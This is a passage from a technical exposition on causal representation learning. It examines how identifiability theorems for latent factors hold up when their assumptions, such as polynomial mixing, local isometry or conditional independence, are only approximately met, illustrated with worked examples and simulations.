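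Held-out interventions can expose false models that fit the training environments. In the chain example, the factors $P$ and $Q$ fit two datasets perfectly. Suppose the experimenter collects a third, in which only the variance of $Z_1$ changes, from 1 to 1/2. The variance of $P$ drops from 2 to 3/2, and the coefficient of $Q$ on $P$ falls from 1 to 1/3, so two mechanisms have changed in the false model. No linear model with one changed mechanism per environment fits all three datasets, although each environment passes the rank and eigenvalue checks when compared with the unperturbed data. The held-out prediction has to concern the individual factors and their mechanisms, since by Bing and colleagues' argument, predicting a target variable in a new environment is not enough.

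For nonlinear models, one can compare held-out likelihoods. In simulations with three factors and a known causal order, von Kügelgen and colleagues found that comparing likelihoods could generally identify the correct intervention targets. A clear difference is evidence against the model with the lower likelihood, but a tie doesn't show which model is correct.

When none of this is possible, a sensitivity analysis can show how badly the condition would have to fail before the conclusion changes. In the hospital example, suppose the warning flag has the same error rate at both hospitals and for both kinds of patient. Differences in patient mix could then explain a mortality gap of at most 2.9 percentage points if the error rate is 2%, 7.5 points if it is 5%, and 16 points if it is 10%. The observed gap of 9.6 points is therefore compatible with biological invariance only if the flag is wrong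 at least 6.3% of the time. This calculation uses only the flagged patients. Adding the unflagged patients narrows the compatible error rate to exactly 10%, which a validation study could check by comparing the flag with expert diagnoses.

Ordinary causal inference has long had the same problem. *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) calls the usual assumption of no hidden confounding untestable in practice. It also mentions instrumental variables as a well-known setting that yields an interval for the causal effect instead of a single value.

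## Checking whether a theorem survives small violations

Most of the usual conditions hold only approximately in practice, so a guarantee is of little use unless small violations cause only small errors. Some identifiability theorems meet this requirement, but others guarantee nothing if the true model is even slightly outside the assumed class, and a theorem's statement does not show which kind it is.

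### When a small piece determines the whole

Buchholz and Schölkopf introduce the problem with two classes of functions that look almost the same. A smooth function has derivatives of every order. An analytic function also equals its own power series around every point, as polynomials, sines and the Gaussian density do. If two analytic functions on the real line agree on an interval, however short, they agree everywhere. Smooth functions have no such rigidity. The function

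$$\varphi(t) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{1-(2t-1)^2}\right) \text{ for } 0<t<1, \qquad \varphi(t) = 0 \text{ otherwise},$$

is smooth, but it is zero for every $t \le 0$, so nobody who saw only that part could predict the bump to the right of it.

On a bounded interval, a polynomial can approximate this bump to within any tolerance. Measurements of limited precision therefore can't show whether a function is analytic or merely smooth. Yet assuming that it is analytic justifies extrapolating from a tiny region to the whole line, while assuming only smoothness justifies no extrapolation at all.

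Identifiability proofs often use the fact that an analytic function's values on a small open region determine it everywhere. When Ahuja and colleagues prove affine recovery for polynomial mixing, they start with a key equation that holds only where there are data, use analyticity to extend it to the whole space, and then compare coefficients. Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2022) also use analytic function theory in *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information*. They prove affine recovery when the mixing function is injective and piecewise linear (ReLU networks are piecewise linear) and the factors follow a mixture of Gaussians. Roughly, each linear piece turns a Gaussian into a fragment of another Gaussian, and a fragment of an analytic density determines the rest.

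### The density argument

Buchholz and Schölkopf consider a theorem about a class $\mathcal F$ of mixing functions with these properties:

1. If the mixing function lies in $\mathcal F$, the factors are identifiable up to the allowed ambiguity.
2. If the mixing function may be any continuous injective function, they are not. For $f$ in $\mathcal F$ there is some $f'$ outside it that gives the observations the same distribution but corresponds to an entirely different representation.
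3. $\mathcal F$ is dense, meaning that for every continuous injective function some member of $\mathcal F$ comes as close to it as one likes.

One would like to prove that if the true mixing function is within a small distance of $\mathcal F$, the representation is nearly right. The natural distance is

$$\mathrm{dist}(f', \mathcal F) = \inf_{g \in \mathcal F}\ \sup_z |f'(z) - g(z)|,$$

and by the third property it is zero for every continuous injective $f'$. The hoped-for theorem would then cover all of these functions, including those for which the second property makes recovery impossible. So no such theorem can be true.

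There is trouble even if the truth lies exactly in $\mathcal F$. Take the false solution $f'$ and a sequence $f_1, f_2, \dots$ in $\mathcal F$ that converges to it. Each $f_i$ is a legitimate candidate, and once $f_i$ is close enough to $f'$, its representation is badly wrong too. To compare its observations with the true ones, we can use the Wasserstein distance $W_2$, the smallest root-mean-square distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into another. Moving each point $f'(z)$ to $f_i(z)$ is one way to do it, so

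$$W_2\big(f_i(z), f(z)\big) = W_2\big(f_i(z), f'(z)\big) \le \sup_z |f_i(z) - f'(z)| \to 0.$$

*Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023), which contains an earlier version of the argument, calls such models "almost spurious solutions". One could reject all of them with exact knowledge of the distribution, but infinitely many remain if that knowledge has any fixed amount of imprecision.

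### Polynomial and piecewise linear mixing

For polynomials we can write an almost spurious solution down. Suppose two factors are uniform on a disc of radius 1, and the observation is simply $x = z$. Let the encoder swirl the disc, turning each point by the angle $2\pi r^2$, where $r$ is its distance from the centre. The decoder has to undo this, for which it needs $\cos(2\pi r^2)$ and $\sin(2\pi r^2)$. These aren't polynomials, but we can cut off their power series after the 20th power of the angle. Since $r^2 = z_1^2 + z_2^2$, the decoder is then a polynomial of degree 41, and its error is at most

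$$\frac{(2\pi)^{21}}{21!} \approx 0.0011.$$

The autoencoder reconstructs every observation to within about a thousandth of the disc's radius. Perfect reconstruction by a decoder from the class would guarantee a linear $R^2$ of 1, but the autoencoder's linear $R^2$ is 0.10.

The obstacle is that Ahuja and colleagues require the decoder's coefficient matrix to have full column rank, so with $d$ factors and degree $p$ there must be at least $\binom{p+d}{d}$ measurements per observation. For a fixed number of measurements this caps the degree, and *Learning Linear Causal Representations* notes that the third property may therefore fail. The protection this gives depends on the number of factors. With two factors, degree 41 needs 903 measurements, and a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels provides enough, with 1,024. One can embed the example in such an image and add tiny higher-order terms to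 obtain full rank. With ten factors, a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels allows only degree 6, but Ahuja and colleagues also prove a version for sparse polynomials that needs far fewer measurements, which weakens the cap.

Piecewise linear mixing has no such cap. Kivva and colleagues allow any number of linear pieces and any number of Gaussians in the mixture, and the analyst need not know either number. They present it as an advantage that their models can approximate any distribution, so that identifiability does not reduce representational capacity. By the density argument, this flexibility makes the guarantee brittle. If one approximates a smooth swirl with linear pieces, halving their width reduces the error in position to about a quarter and the error in the density to about half. The jumps in density at the edges of the pieces, which expose the false solution, can therefore be made arbitrarily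 small.

### A network that leaves the true solution

Buchholz and Schölkopf tested whether this matters when training a variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE's encoder adds random noise to each code before the decoder reconstructs the observation, and the loss also penalizes codes whose overall distribution is far from a standard Gaussian.

They started with two standard Gaussian factors and a radius-dependent rotation by the angle $5\varphi(|z|^2)$, where $\varphi$ is the bump function above. The rotation reaches about 105 degrees at radius 0.71 and vanishes at the centre and beyond radius 1. They trained an encoder and a decoder, each with three hidden residual layers of 64 neurons, on matched pairs of points until the networks reproduced the rotation and its inverse with a mean error below 0.001. They then used the decoder's function $f$ as the true mixing function. Because the rotation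 preserves the Gaussian, the observations $f(z)$ had almost the same distribution as $z$.

Finally, they trained a VAE with ReLU units on these observations, initializing it at the true solution, with $f$ as the decoder and the learned inverse as the encoder. They set the initial noise low, so that the encoder was nearly deterministic. By Kivva and colleagues' theorem, $f$ is identifiable up to a linear map. Training nevertheless moved the VAE away from the true solution to an orthogonal transformation of the data, that is, a rotation or reflection.

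The VAE began at the right answer, so a failed search cannot explain this result. Buchholz and Schölkopf conclude that the learning signal in the data was too weak to overcome the method's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit about equally well. The bias comes from noise in the code. If the decoder stretches small distances by factors $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ in two perpendicular directions, code noise of variance $\tau^2$ adds about $\tau^2(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2)$ to the squared reconstruction error. For an area-preserving map $\sigma_1\sigma_2 = 1$, so the sum is smallest when both factors are 1, as they are for an orthogonal map. The exact rotation in the experiment stretches some distances about 14-fold, which makes the added error much larger than this minimum.

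That calculation also limits what the experiment can prove. A VAE does not maximise the exact likelihood of a noise-free model, so the true solution may not have been the optimum of its loss. A method that fits the exact likelihood might have stayed at the true solution. Buchholz and Schölkopf illustrate the outcome with a plot of one two-dimensional example, which they built so that the true mixing function was complicated and had a simple alternative. If the true mixing function had been the simple one, the same bias would have helped. The experiment shows that an identifiable solution can be unstable under a common training method, but not how often this happens with real data.

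The theorems remain correct and useful, and Buchholz and Schölkopf themselves call them important theoretical contributions. A theorem of this kind shows that the exact distribution contains the information, and other proofs can build on it, as Ahuja and colleagues' result on hard interventions does. The density argument is also a worst-case argument, which proves that bad near-solutions exist but not that training will find them. Kivva and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which VAEs with mixture priors appeared to learn identifiable representations, and offer their theorem as the explanation. Given the density argument, the networks' preference for simple functions may instead account for much of this apparent success.

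### Bounding the complexity

If unlimited flexibility causes the problem, the obvious remedy is to limit it. In the disc example, the best decoder of degree 5 fails to reconstruct about 15% of the variance, so an analyst who allowed no higher degree would notice the misfit. A much gentler swirl would still go unnoticed, but it would also distort the factors less, which is the gradual behaviour one wants.

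This also works for polynomials on a bounded region with a maximum degree, a maximum coefficient size, and a margin that keeps them away from non-injective functions. This set is compact, so every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a member. If the set contained a sequence of badly wrong models that fit better and better, a subsequence would converge to a badly wrong model that fits perfectly, which the identifiability theorem rules out. The same reasoning applies to piecewise linear functions with a limited number of pieces and limited slopes.

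This approach requires the truth to lie within the limits, or nearly so. *Learning Linear Causal Representations* makes this point about the minimum description length principle, which favours the simplest model that fits. The principle selects the truth only if simple functions approximate the truth better than they approximate any false solution, which is hard to verify in practice. This condition failed in the VAE experiment, where the simple solution was the wrong one. Compactness also guarantees only that some level of fit is good enough, without specifying that level.

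Ahuja and colleagues give a more explicit result for decoders that are only approximately polynomial. The analyst fixes the degree and accepts a small reconstruction error. The theorem also requires bounded coefficients, a lower bound on a matrix's smallest singular value, encoder outputs that stay away from zero, and factors that range over at least a large cube $[-M, M]^d$. The learned factors are then approximately polynomials in the true ones, and the weight on a term of degree $k$ shrinks roughly like $1/M^{k-1}$. At the edge of the cube, however, such a term can still contribute about $M^k/M^{k-1} = M$, as much as a linear term, so the bound guarantees a nearly linear relation only towards the middle of the range.

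One can limit derivatives instead. For general smooth mixing, Ahuja and colleagues use many hard interventions that fix the same factor at different values. Again one learned coordinate must stay constant on each dataset, so at those values it does not depend on the other factors. If $L$ bounds the second derivatives of the map from true to learned factors, the coordinate's derivatives with respect to the other factors grow by at most $L$ per unit of distance from the nearest such value. If the fixed factor ranges from −1 to 1 and $L = 1$, keeping these derivatives below 0.1 takes ten evenly spaced values, or by their formula about 265 values drawn uniformly at random to be 95% sure. With $L = 10$, these become 100 and about 3,600. The experimenter can't measure $L$, because it depends on the true factors.

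### A procedure for a new theorem

1. Choose one restriction, relax it, and keep all the other conditions. Look for a false solution in the larger class, such as a swirl or Darmois's construction. If there is provably none, the theorem did not need the restriction.
2. Find out whether models inside the original class can approximate that false solution arbitrarily well. A claim of universal approximation is a warning sign, as is permission to use any number of pieces, terms or mixture components. Check the class of latent distributions as well as the mixing functions.
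3. If they can, do not rely on the guarantee for real data without a limit on complexity. There must also be some reason from the subject matter to think that the truth respects the limit and the false solutions do not.
4. If they cannot, look for a measure of the violation and a theorem that bounds the error in terms of it. Li and colleagues have both for observations that are not quite conditionally independent. Recovery stays exact while the violation is small compared with the gaps between certain spectral values, and a separate bound on the error covers larger violations.
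5. Check which distance the bound uses. Buchholz and Schölkopf have a positive result for mixing functions close to a local isometry, but it compares derivatives and supposes that the analyst knows the surface on which the observations lie. If one compares positions only, local isometries can approximate any such surface, by a theorem of John Nash from 1954. With noisy or finite data, one would therefore need a further penalty, for instance on higher derivatives. Comparing first derivatives does not rescue polynomials or piecewise linear functions, which can approximate those too.
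6. Simulate data from a plausible truth. Start the actual training method once at the truth and once at a false solution, and see where each run ends.

The main theorem of *Learning Linear Causal Representations* allows practically any smooth injective mixing function, so there is little to relax in that assumption. It does assume linear causal relations with Gaussian noise, and an intervention on every factor. Without the Gaussian assumption, a false model can fit the data. For example, suppose two independent factors are uniform between −1 and 1, and two interventions each widen one of them to the range from −3 to 3. A model in which the first factor causes the second then fits all three datasets exactly. But a Gaussian cannot approximate a uniform distribution arbitrarily well, so the density argument does not apply to this example. A quantitative bound would be needed to determine how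 much error slightly non-Gaussian noise would cause.

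## Bounding the error when the assumptions hold only approximately

Buchholz and Schölkopf bound the error when the mixing is nearly isometric, and Li and colleagues bound it when the observations are not quite conditionally independent. Both bounds depend on the size of the violation and contain quantities that a user cannot observe.

### Measuring the distance from a local isometry

The Jacobian $Df(s)$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of the mixing function $f$ at the point $s$. Its singular values $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_d$ measure how much $f$ stretches short segments in $d$ perpendicular directions. A local isometry preserves the lengths of short segments, so all its singular values are 1. Horan, Richardson and Weiss proved in 2021 that independent non-Gaussian factors are identifiable up to reordering and sign flips when $f$ is exactly a local isometry.

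For other functions, the distance from the Jacobian to the nearest rotation is

$$\mathrm{dist}\big(Df(s), SO(d)\big) = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^d (\sigma_i - 1)^2\Big)^{1/2},$$

where $SO(d)$ is the set of all rotations. Buchholz and Schölkopf add this up over the region $\Omega$ in which the factors lie, and do the same for the inverse Jacobian:

$$\Theta_p(f,\Omega) = \left(\int_\Omega \mathrm{dist}\big(Df(s), SO(d)\big)^p + \mathrm{dist}\big(Df(s)^{-1}, SO(d)\big)^p \, ds\right)^{1/p}.$$

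The inverse matters when $f$ nearly merges different settings of the factors. If $f$ shrinks lengths in one direction to a hundredth, the first distance is only 0.99 but the second is 99. When there are more measurements than factors, the Jacobian has more rows than columns, and the same formula applies to its singular values.

A result by Buchholz and Schölkopf gives some reason to expect a small $\Theta$ in high dimensions. They consider mixing functions whose $D$ output coordinates are independent draws from a smooth random process that treats all factors alike. After rescaling, the expected value of $\sum_i (\sigma_i - 1)^2$ is at most $(d^2+d)/D$. With ten factors and a 64 by 64 colour image, this is about 0.009, so a typical singular value is within about 3% of 1. Real pixels are far from independent, though. If the image behaved like only 100 independent measurements, the bound would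 be 1.1 and would hardly restrict the singular values.

### From many rotations to one

A map whose Jacobian is close to some rotation at every point might still use different rotations in different places. Friesecke, James and Müller proved in 2002, in work on elastic materials, that it can do this only to a limited extent. If one part of a rubber sheet turns and the neighbouring part does not, the rubber between them has to stretch. Formally, for a bounded connected region $\Omega$ with a reasonably regular boundary there is a constant $C$ such that every map $u$ has a single rotation $A$ and shift $b$ with

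$$\left(\int_\Omega |u(s) - As - b|^q\, ds\right)^{1/q} \le C \left(\int_\Omega \mathrm{dist}\big(Du(s), SO(d)\big)^p\, ds\right)^{1/p}, \qquad q = \frac{pd}{d-p},$$

for $1 < p < d$. The swirl with angle $\pi r^2/2$ that defeats nonlinear ICA does not contradict this, because it is far from isometric. At radius 1 it stretches some short segments about 3.4-fold.

Buchholz and Schölkopf turn this rigidity theorem into a result about representations. The analyst considers all models that reproduce the observed distribution exactly, and chooses the one whose decoder $g$ has the inverse closest to a local isometry. Then

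$$g^{-1}(f(s)) = As + b + h(s), \qquad \big(\mathbb E|h(s)|^q\big)^{1/q} \le C_1\, \Theta_p(f,\Omega),$$

so the learned representation is a rotation of the true factors plus a bounded nonlinear remainder. The proof uses the fact that the true $f$ is itself one of the candidates, so the inverse of $g$ is at least as isometric as that of $f$. The composition $g^{-1}\circ f$ is therefore nearly isometric too, and the rigidity theorem applies to it. If the analyst finds only a model within $\varepsilon$ of the best value, the bound grows by a term proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/p}$.

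When there are as many measurements as factors, the analyst can set $g$ to the identity and keep the raw data. When there are more, the observations lie on a curved surface, and $g^{-1}$ flattens it with as little stretching as possible.

The constant $C_1$ depends on the shape of $\Omega$, and it can be large. Take $s_1$ uniform between −50 and 50 and $s_2$ uniform between −1/2 and 1/2, and bend this long strip into an arc of radius 50:

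$$x_1 = (50 + s_2)\sin(s_1/50), \qquad x_2 = (50+s_2)\cos(s_1/50) - 50.$$

Every short segment keeps its length to within 1%, but the two ends of the strip point in directions 115 degrees apart, and no linear function of the observations correlates with $s_2$ at more than 0.035. The bend moves the observations far more than $s_2$ does. Under a local isometry, changing a factor by one unit must move the observation by one unit, which fixes the units of each factor. The strip therefore models any dataset in which one factor changes the measurements a hundred times as much as another.

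One step in the proof also needs an extra condition. Buchholz and Schölkopf bound the deviation of a product of two Jacobians by 3/2 times the sum of the two deviations. This bound holds when both deviations are small but fails for large stretches. If both maps triple all lengths, the product stretches them ninefold, which is a deviation of 8 in each direction, while the bound allows only 6. Limiting how much one of the maps can stretch repairs the step, but the constant in the bound then grows with the limit. A small $\Theta$ doesn't guarantee such a limit, because $\Theta$ is an integral and can be small even if $f$ stretches a tiny region enormously. When there are as many measurements as factors, the rigidity theorem applies directly to $f$, so the step is unnecessary.

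### Slightly nonlinear ICA

The representation is now nearly a rotation of independent factors, which is almost the setting of linear ICA. Buchholz and Schölkopf study the general case

$$x = As + \eta\, h(s),$$

where $A$ is invertible, the sources $s_i$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and $\eta$ is small. They define $A$ as the best linear fit of $x$ on $s$, so that $h$ is uncorrelated with every source.

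Standard ICA algorithms first whiten the data, which means transforming them linearly so that all components are uncorrelated and have unit variance. They then look for directions $w$ at which the average of some function $G(w^\top x)$, called the contrast function, has a local maximum or minimum. Common choices are $G(y) = \log\cosh y$ and $G(y) = y^4$. With exactly linear mixing, each source corresponds to one such direction, provided that

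$$\alpha_i = \mathbb E\big[s_i\, G'(s_i) - G''(s_i)\big] \ne 0.$$

For $G(y) = y^4$ this number is $4(\mathbb E[s_i^4] - 3)$, which is 0 for a Gaussian source, −4.8 for a uniform source and 12 for a Laplace source. Its magnitude measures how far the source's fourth moment is from that of a Gaussian.

Buchholz and Schölkopf prove that a small perturbation moves these directions only slightly. Below some threshold $\eta_0$, there is still a local maximum or minimum within a distance of order $\eta$ of each correct direction. To first order, and with $A$ equal to the identity, the estimate of source $j$ picks up a multiple of each other source $i$:

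$$\varepsilon_i = \frac{\eta}{\alpha_j}\Big(\mathbb E\big[h_j(s)\, G''(s_j)\, s_i\big] + \mathbb E\big[h_i(s)\, G'(s_j)\big]\Big).$$

Dividing by $\alpha_j$ makes the estimates of nearly Gaussian sources sensitive to perturbations. If a source has a fourth moment of 3.1, then $\alpha_j = 0.4$, and a perturbation with the same expectations contaminates its estimate twelve times as much as it would the estimate of a uniform source.

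The recovered sources $\hat s$ satisfy

$$\mathrm{MCC}(\hat s, s) \ge 1 - C_2\,\eta^2.$$

The error in the directions is of order $\eta$, but the loss in MCC is of order $\eta^2$, because the contamination is uncorrelated with the source. If an estimate equals the source plus uncorrelated contamination of standard deviation $c$, its correlation with the source is $1/\sqrt{1+c^2}$, or about $1 - c^2/2$.

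### A worked example

Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be independent and uniform between $-\sqrt3$ and $\sqrt3$, which gives them unit variance, and let

$$x_1 = s_1 + \eta\,(s_2^2 - 1), \qquad x_2 = s_2.$$

The fourth moment of each source is 9/5, so $s_2^2 - 1$ has variance $9/5 - 1 = 0.8$. It is also uncorrelated with both sources. Replacing $s_2$ by $-s_2$ flips $x_2$ and leaves $x_1$ alone, so neither axis has a reason to tilt one way and not the other. With $G(y) = y^4$, one can check that the two axes are the only minima for every value of $\eta$ in the table below. ICA therefore returns $x_1$ and $x_2$, up to scale, and

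$$\mathrm{corr}(x_1, s_1) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 0.8\,\eta^2}}, \qquad \mathrm{corr}(x_2, s_2) = 1.$$

| $\eta$ | Nonlinear share of the variance of $x_1$ | Correlation of $x_1$ with $s_1$ | MCC | Lower bound on MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8% | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| 0.25 | 4.8% | 0.976 | 0.988 | 0.975 |
| 0.5 | 16.7% | 0.913 | 0.956 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 44.4% | 0.745 | 0.873 | 0.60 |

The last column comes from a lemma of Buchholz and Schölkopf, which gives $1 - 0.4\eta^2$ here. The bound is good for small $\eta$, but computing it requires knowing $h$. MCC is also an average, so the perfect recovery of $s_2$ partly hides the poorer recovery of $s_1$. With ten factors, an MCC of 0.95 can come from nine perfect correlations and one of 0.5.

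Because this example is symmetric, it does not show the error in the directions. Replacing the quadratic term with $s_2^3 - 1.8\,s_2$, which is also uncorrelated with the sources, breaks the symmetry. The first-order formula then gives $x_2 - 0.51\,\eta\, x_1$ as the estimate of $s_2$. At $\eta = 0.1$, this contamination is about 5%, and the estimate's correlation with $s_2$ is still 0.999.

In other cases, a small violation causes a much larger error. Buchholz and Schölkopf simulated five Laplace sources with random mixing matrices and a cubic perturbation, using a million samples per run. They started the algorithm at the correct answer to avoid unrelated local optima. For $\eta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, the errors grew roughly at the predicted rates. But by the time $\eta$ reached about 0.1, the error was already of order 1, even though the nonlinear part made up only around 1% of the variance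 of the observations. This is probably partly because the general version of the formula contains $A^{-1}h$ in place of $h$, and random matrices often have a small singular value that makes $A^{-1}$ large. The heavy tails of cubed Laplace variables probably contribute too.

### The combined theorem in practice

Putting the two results together gives a recipe: find the most isometric model that fits the data, then run linear ICA on its representation. If the independent factors have bounded, connected support and $\Theta_p(f,\Omega)$ is small enough, Buchholz and Schölkopf obtain

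$$\mathrm{MCC}(\hat s, s) \ge 1 - C_3\, \Theta_p^2(f, \Omega).$$

When $\Theta_p$ is zero, this bound gives the exact result for local isometries. Unlike the guarantees for polynomial and piecewise linear mixing, it weakens gradually as $\Theta_p$ grows, until the right-hand side is negative and the bound is vacuous.

A user can't compute a number from this inequality, because $\Theta$ depends on the unseen mixing function. The data can, however, give a lower limit on $\Theta$. The true model is one of those that fit the data, so its inverse is no closer to a local isometry than the most nearly isometric one the analyst can find. If even that one stretches a lot, the assumption is false. If it stretches little, the assumption may still be false, because the true mixing function may belong to a different, less isometric model. When there are as many measurements as factors, the identity always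 fits without any stretching, so this test can never reject the assumption.

The constants are also unknown, and $\Theta$ has no natural scale for judging whether it is small. In the worked example at $\eta = 0.1$, with the log-cosh contrast, the theorem uses $p = 1.2$ and $\Theta_p$ is about 1.8. Its square is 3.2, whereas MCC has fallen by only 0.002. If $C_3$ were 1, the bound would be vacuous even though recovery is nearly perfect. $\Theta$ is large because it adds up deviations over the whole volume of $\Omega$, which is 12 for two uniform factors of unit variance and about 250,000 for ten.

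The recipe is hard to carry out. Choosing $g$ is a non-convex optimisation over all models that fit exactly. The ICA step guarantees only that good local optima exist and that gradient methods will find them if started close enough, though linear ICA has the same limitation.

The support of the factors must be connected. Suppose the factors form two separate clusters, and $f$ leaves one unchanged and rotates the other by 90 degrees. Then $\Theta$ is zero, but no single rotation describes the map. Images of several distinct kinds of object may well have this structure. Rare cases that connect the clusters help little, because the constant depends on a lower bound on the density and grows as those cases become rarer. If the factors are also independent, connected support means that they fill a box, so every combination of their values must be possible.

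The theorem is therefore more useful for identifying conditions that increase the error than for calculating how large it will be. Factors with very unequal effects, nearly Gaussian sources, ill-conditioned mixing and clustered data all increase it. A user can simulate plausible amounts of each and measure the resulting error.

### Noise that depends on the latent variables

Li and colleagues address a different violation. Suppose the latent variable is whether a patient has lung cancer, and the observation is a chest X-ray. How deeply the patient breathed in, which may itself depend on the disease, affects several regions of the image at once. These regions therefore remain dependent even among patients with the same disease status, whereas earlier theorems assume they are independent given that status.

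Those theorems use a method that Hu and Schennach introduced in 2008, and it is easiest to follow when every variable takes finitely many values. Split the observation into three parts $a$, $b$ and $c$. Let $L_{a|z}$ be the matrix whose columns are the distributions of $a$ in each latent state, and define $L_{z|c}$ and $L_{a|c}$ in the same way. For one fixed value of $b$, let $\Lambda_b$ be the diagonal matrix of its probabilities $p(b \mid z)$, and let $L_{a,b|c}$ contain the probabilities of $a$ together with that value of $b$, given $c$. Conditional independence implies

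$$L_{a,b|c} = L_{a|z}\,\Lambda_b\,L_{z|c}, \qquad L_{a|c} = L_{a|z}\,L_{z|c}.$$

Dividing one by the other removes $L_{z|c}$:

$$L_{a,b|c}\,L_{a|c}^{-1} = L_{a|z}\,\Lambda_b\,L_{a|z}^{-1}.$$

The left side contains only observable quantities. Its eigenvalues are the probabilities $p(b\mid z)$, and its eigenvectors are the distributions of $a$ in each state. For continuous variables, integral operators replace the matrices and spectral values replace the eigenvalues.

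If conditional independence fails, the two sides differ by a perturbation, which Li and colleagues call $Per$:

$$L_{a|z}\,\Lambda_b\,L_{a|z}^{-1} = L_{a,b|c}\,L_{a|c}^{-1} + Per.$$

A standard result then limits how far each spectral value can move to $\kappa\,\overline{Per}$. Here $\overline{Per}$ is an upper bound on the size of $Per$, and $\kappa = \|L_{a|z}\|\,\|L_{a|z}^{-1}\|$ measures how hard it is to tell the latent states apart from $a$. Recovery stays exact as long as

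$$\overline{Per} < \eta = \frac{\text{smallest gap between spectral values}}{2\kappa} - \alpha, \qquad \alpha > 0,$$

because the spectral values then cannot merge. (The $\eta$ and $\alpha$ here have nothing to do with those in the ICA results.) Outside this regime, the distance between the learned representation and the nearest allowed transformation of the true factors is at most

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{\kappa\,\overline{Per} + \hat\kappa\,\widehat{Per}}{c_\Theta},$$

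where the terms with hats belong to the fitted model. The constant $c_\Theta$ measures how strongly the distribution of $b$ responds to changes in the latent variables.

### What exact recovery means

A two-state example shows how much depends on the independence being exact. Half of the patients are ill. Region $a$ of the X-ray looks abnormal in 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones, and region $b$ in 70% and 30%. Region $c$ is independent of the other two within each group, and 75% of the patients in whom it looks abnormal are ill, against 25% of the rest. If $a$ and $b$ were also independent within each group, the eigenvalues of the observed matrix would be the correct probabilities for region $b$, 0.70 and 0.30.

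Now suppose breathing raises the probability that both regions look abnormal by 0.05 in each group, without changing how often either one does. The eigenvalues become 0.77 and 0.23, and the eigenvectors imply that region $a$ looks abnormal in 91% of ill patients and 9% of healthy ones. A model with conditional independence and these wrong probabilities fits the joint distribution of all three regions perfectly. For a patient with abnormalities in both $a$ and $b$, this model gives a 97% probability of illness, but the true probability is 85%.

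This case lies inside the exact regime for small $\alpha$, because the perturbation has size 0.1 and the threshold is about 0.16, given $\kappa$ of 1.67 and a gap of 0.54. The two inferred groups correspond to the two real groups, but their probabilities may be wrong. This does not contradict the theorem, which guarantees only that the learned latent variable is an invertible function of the true one.

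The direction of the dependence also matters. If breathing lowers the joint probability by 0.05, the eigenvalues are 0.58 and 0.42. If it lowers the probability by 0.06, both eigenvalues are 0.50 and the method can no longer separate the groups. In practice, a user would also have to bound $Per$ without knowing the latent variable. The general bound of Li and colleagues multiplies the dependence by the norm of $L_{a|c}^{-1}$, which is 3.3 here. For the increase of 0.05, the bound is 0.33, more than three times the true size of the perturbation, so the condition for exact recovery appears to fail.

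### Problems with the stated conditions

Li and colleagues state their conditions inconsistently. The condition for exact recovery is $\overline{Per} < \eta^{-1}$ in one place and $\overline{Per} < \eta$ elsewhere, including in the proofs. Only the second makes sense, since wider gaps should allow larger perturbations. The second term of the error bound contains $\hat\kappa$ in the main text but $\kappa$ in the appendix's restatement of the theorem.

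A more serious problem arises when $z$ is continuous and $p(b \mid z)$ varies continuously with it. The spectral values then fill an interval, so the smallest gap is zero, $\eta$ is negative, and no perturbation is small enough. As stated, the exact theorem can therefore apply to a latent variable with finitely many states, such as a diagnosis, but not to a continuous one, such as the size of a tumour. Yet the further result that separates the individual factors requires them to be continuous, because it takes derivatives with respect to them.

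The approximate theorem does not need a gap, but it assumes that whenever the true and learned distributions of $b$ are close, the learned factors are close to an allowed transformation of the true ones. This is a strong assumption, and it is most of what one would want to prove. The argument also tracks the spectral values but not the eigenvectors, which link the values for different readings of $b$ to the same latent state. In the X-ray example, the eigenvectors changed as well, from 80% to 91%.

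Li and colleagues' simulated data do not meet these conditions. They draw three latent factors from a standard Gaussian and build three blocks of three measurements, each a slightly nonlinear function of the factors plus noise. Part of the noise is common to all blocks, and the strength of this shared part controls the size of the violation. The factors are continuous, so the gap is zero, and they are unbounded, whereas the approximate theorem requires a compact latent space. Gaussian noise also blurs fine detail so strongly that undoing the blur amplifies errors without limit, which makes $\kappa$ infinite.

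The experiments are still informative about the method, a variational autoencoder that models the dependence of the noise on the factors. In the supposedly exact regime it reached an MCC of 0.87 with its default settings. Changing the weight of one penalty term at a time lowered this to between 0.65 and 0.82. With more factors, the scores fell for both this method and a version that assumes conditional independence:

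| Latent factors | MCC, dependent noise modelled | MCC, conditional independence assumed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| 18 | 0.61 | 0.47 |

Even a perfect model would score below 1 on these data, because the noise means the factors cannot be computed exactly from a single observation. Li and colleagues then increased the common noise to leave the exact regime, and their method again had the highest $R^2$ of the methods compared. This result ranks the methods but does not compare the error with the bound. On MSMT17, a dataset of photographs of 4,101 people, a classifier using the learned representation identified the person correctly 96.2% of the time, compared with 93.1% when the model assumed conditional independence. Like other gains in prediction, this is only weak evidence that the model recovered the factors.

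### Other quantitative results

Nelson and colleagues bound how much the representations from two training runs can differ, but not how far either is from the true one. If both decoders stretch or shrink small distances by at most a factor of $1+L$, the two representations agree up to a rotation or reflection and a shift, with an error proportional to $\sqrt{2L + L^2}$. The square root makes this bound weak for small distortions. At $L = 0.01$ the square root is already 0.14, and the bound multiplies it by the diameter of the representation and an unspecified constant.

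A lower bound on the misfit can also be useful. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) studies methods that look for a representation whose relation to the target is the same in every environment. The right kind of invariance depends on the causal structure, and the paper analyses the smallest violation that any sufficiently predictive representation must incur when the method imposes the wrong kind. If this minimum is clearly above the sampling error, the wrong choice can be detected from the data. The corresponding guarantee for the right choice assumes that the model class contains the true invariant representation and the best predictor.

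Error bounds for finite samples are scarce in causal representation learning. *Beyond identifiability* (2026) proves such bounds for a linear causal model with few environments and names only one other work in the field that provides them, by Acartürk and colleagues.

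## Working out how much data a guarantee needs

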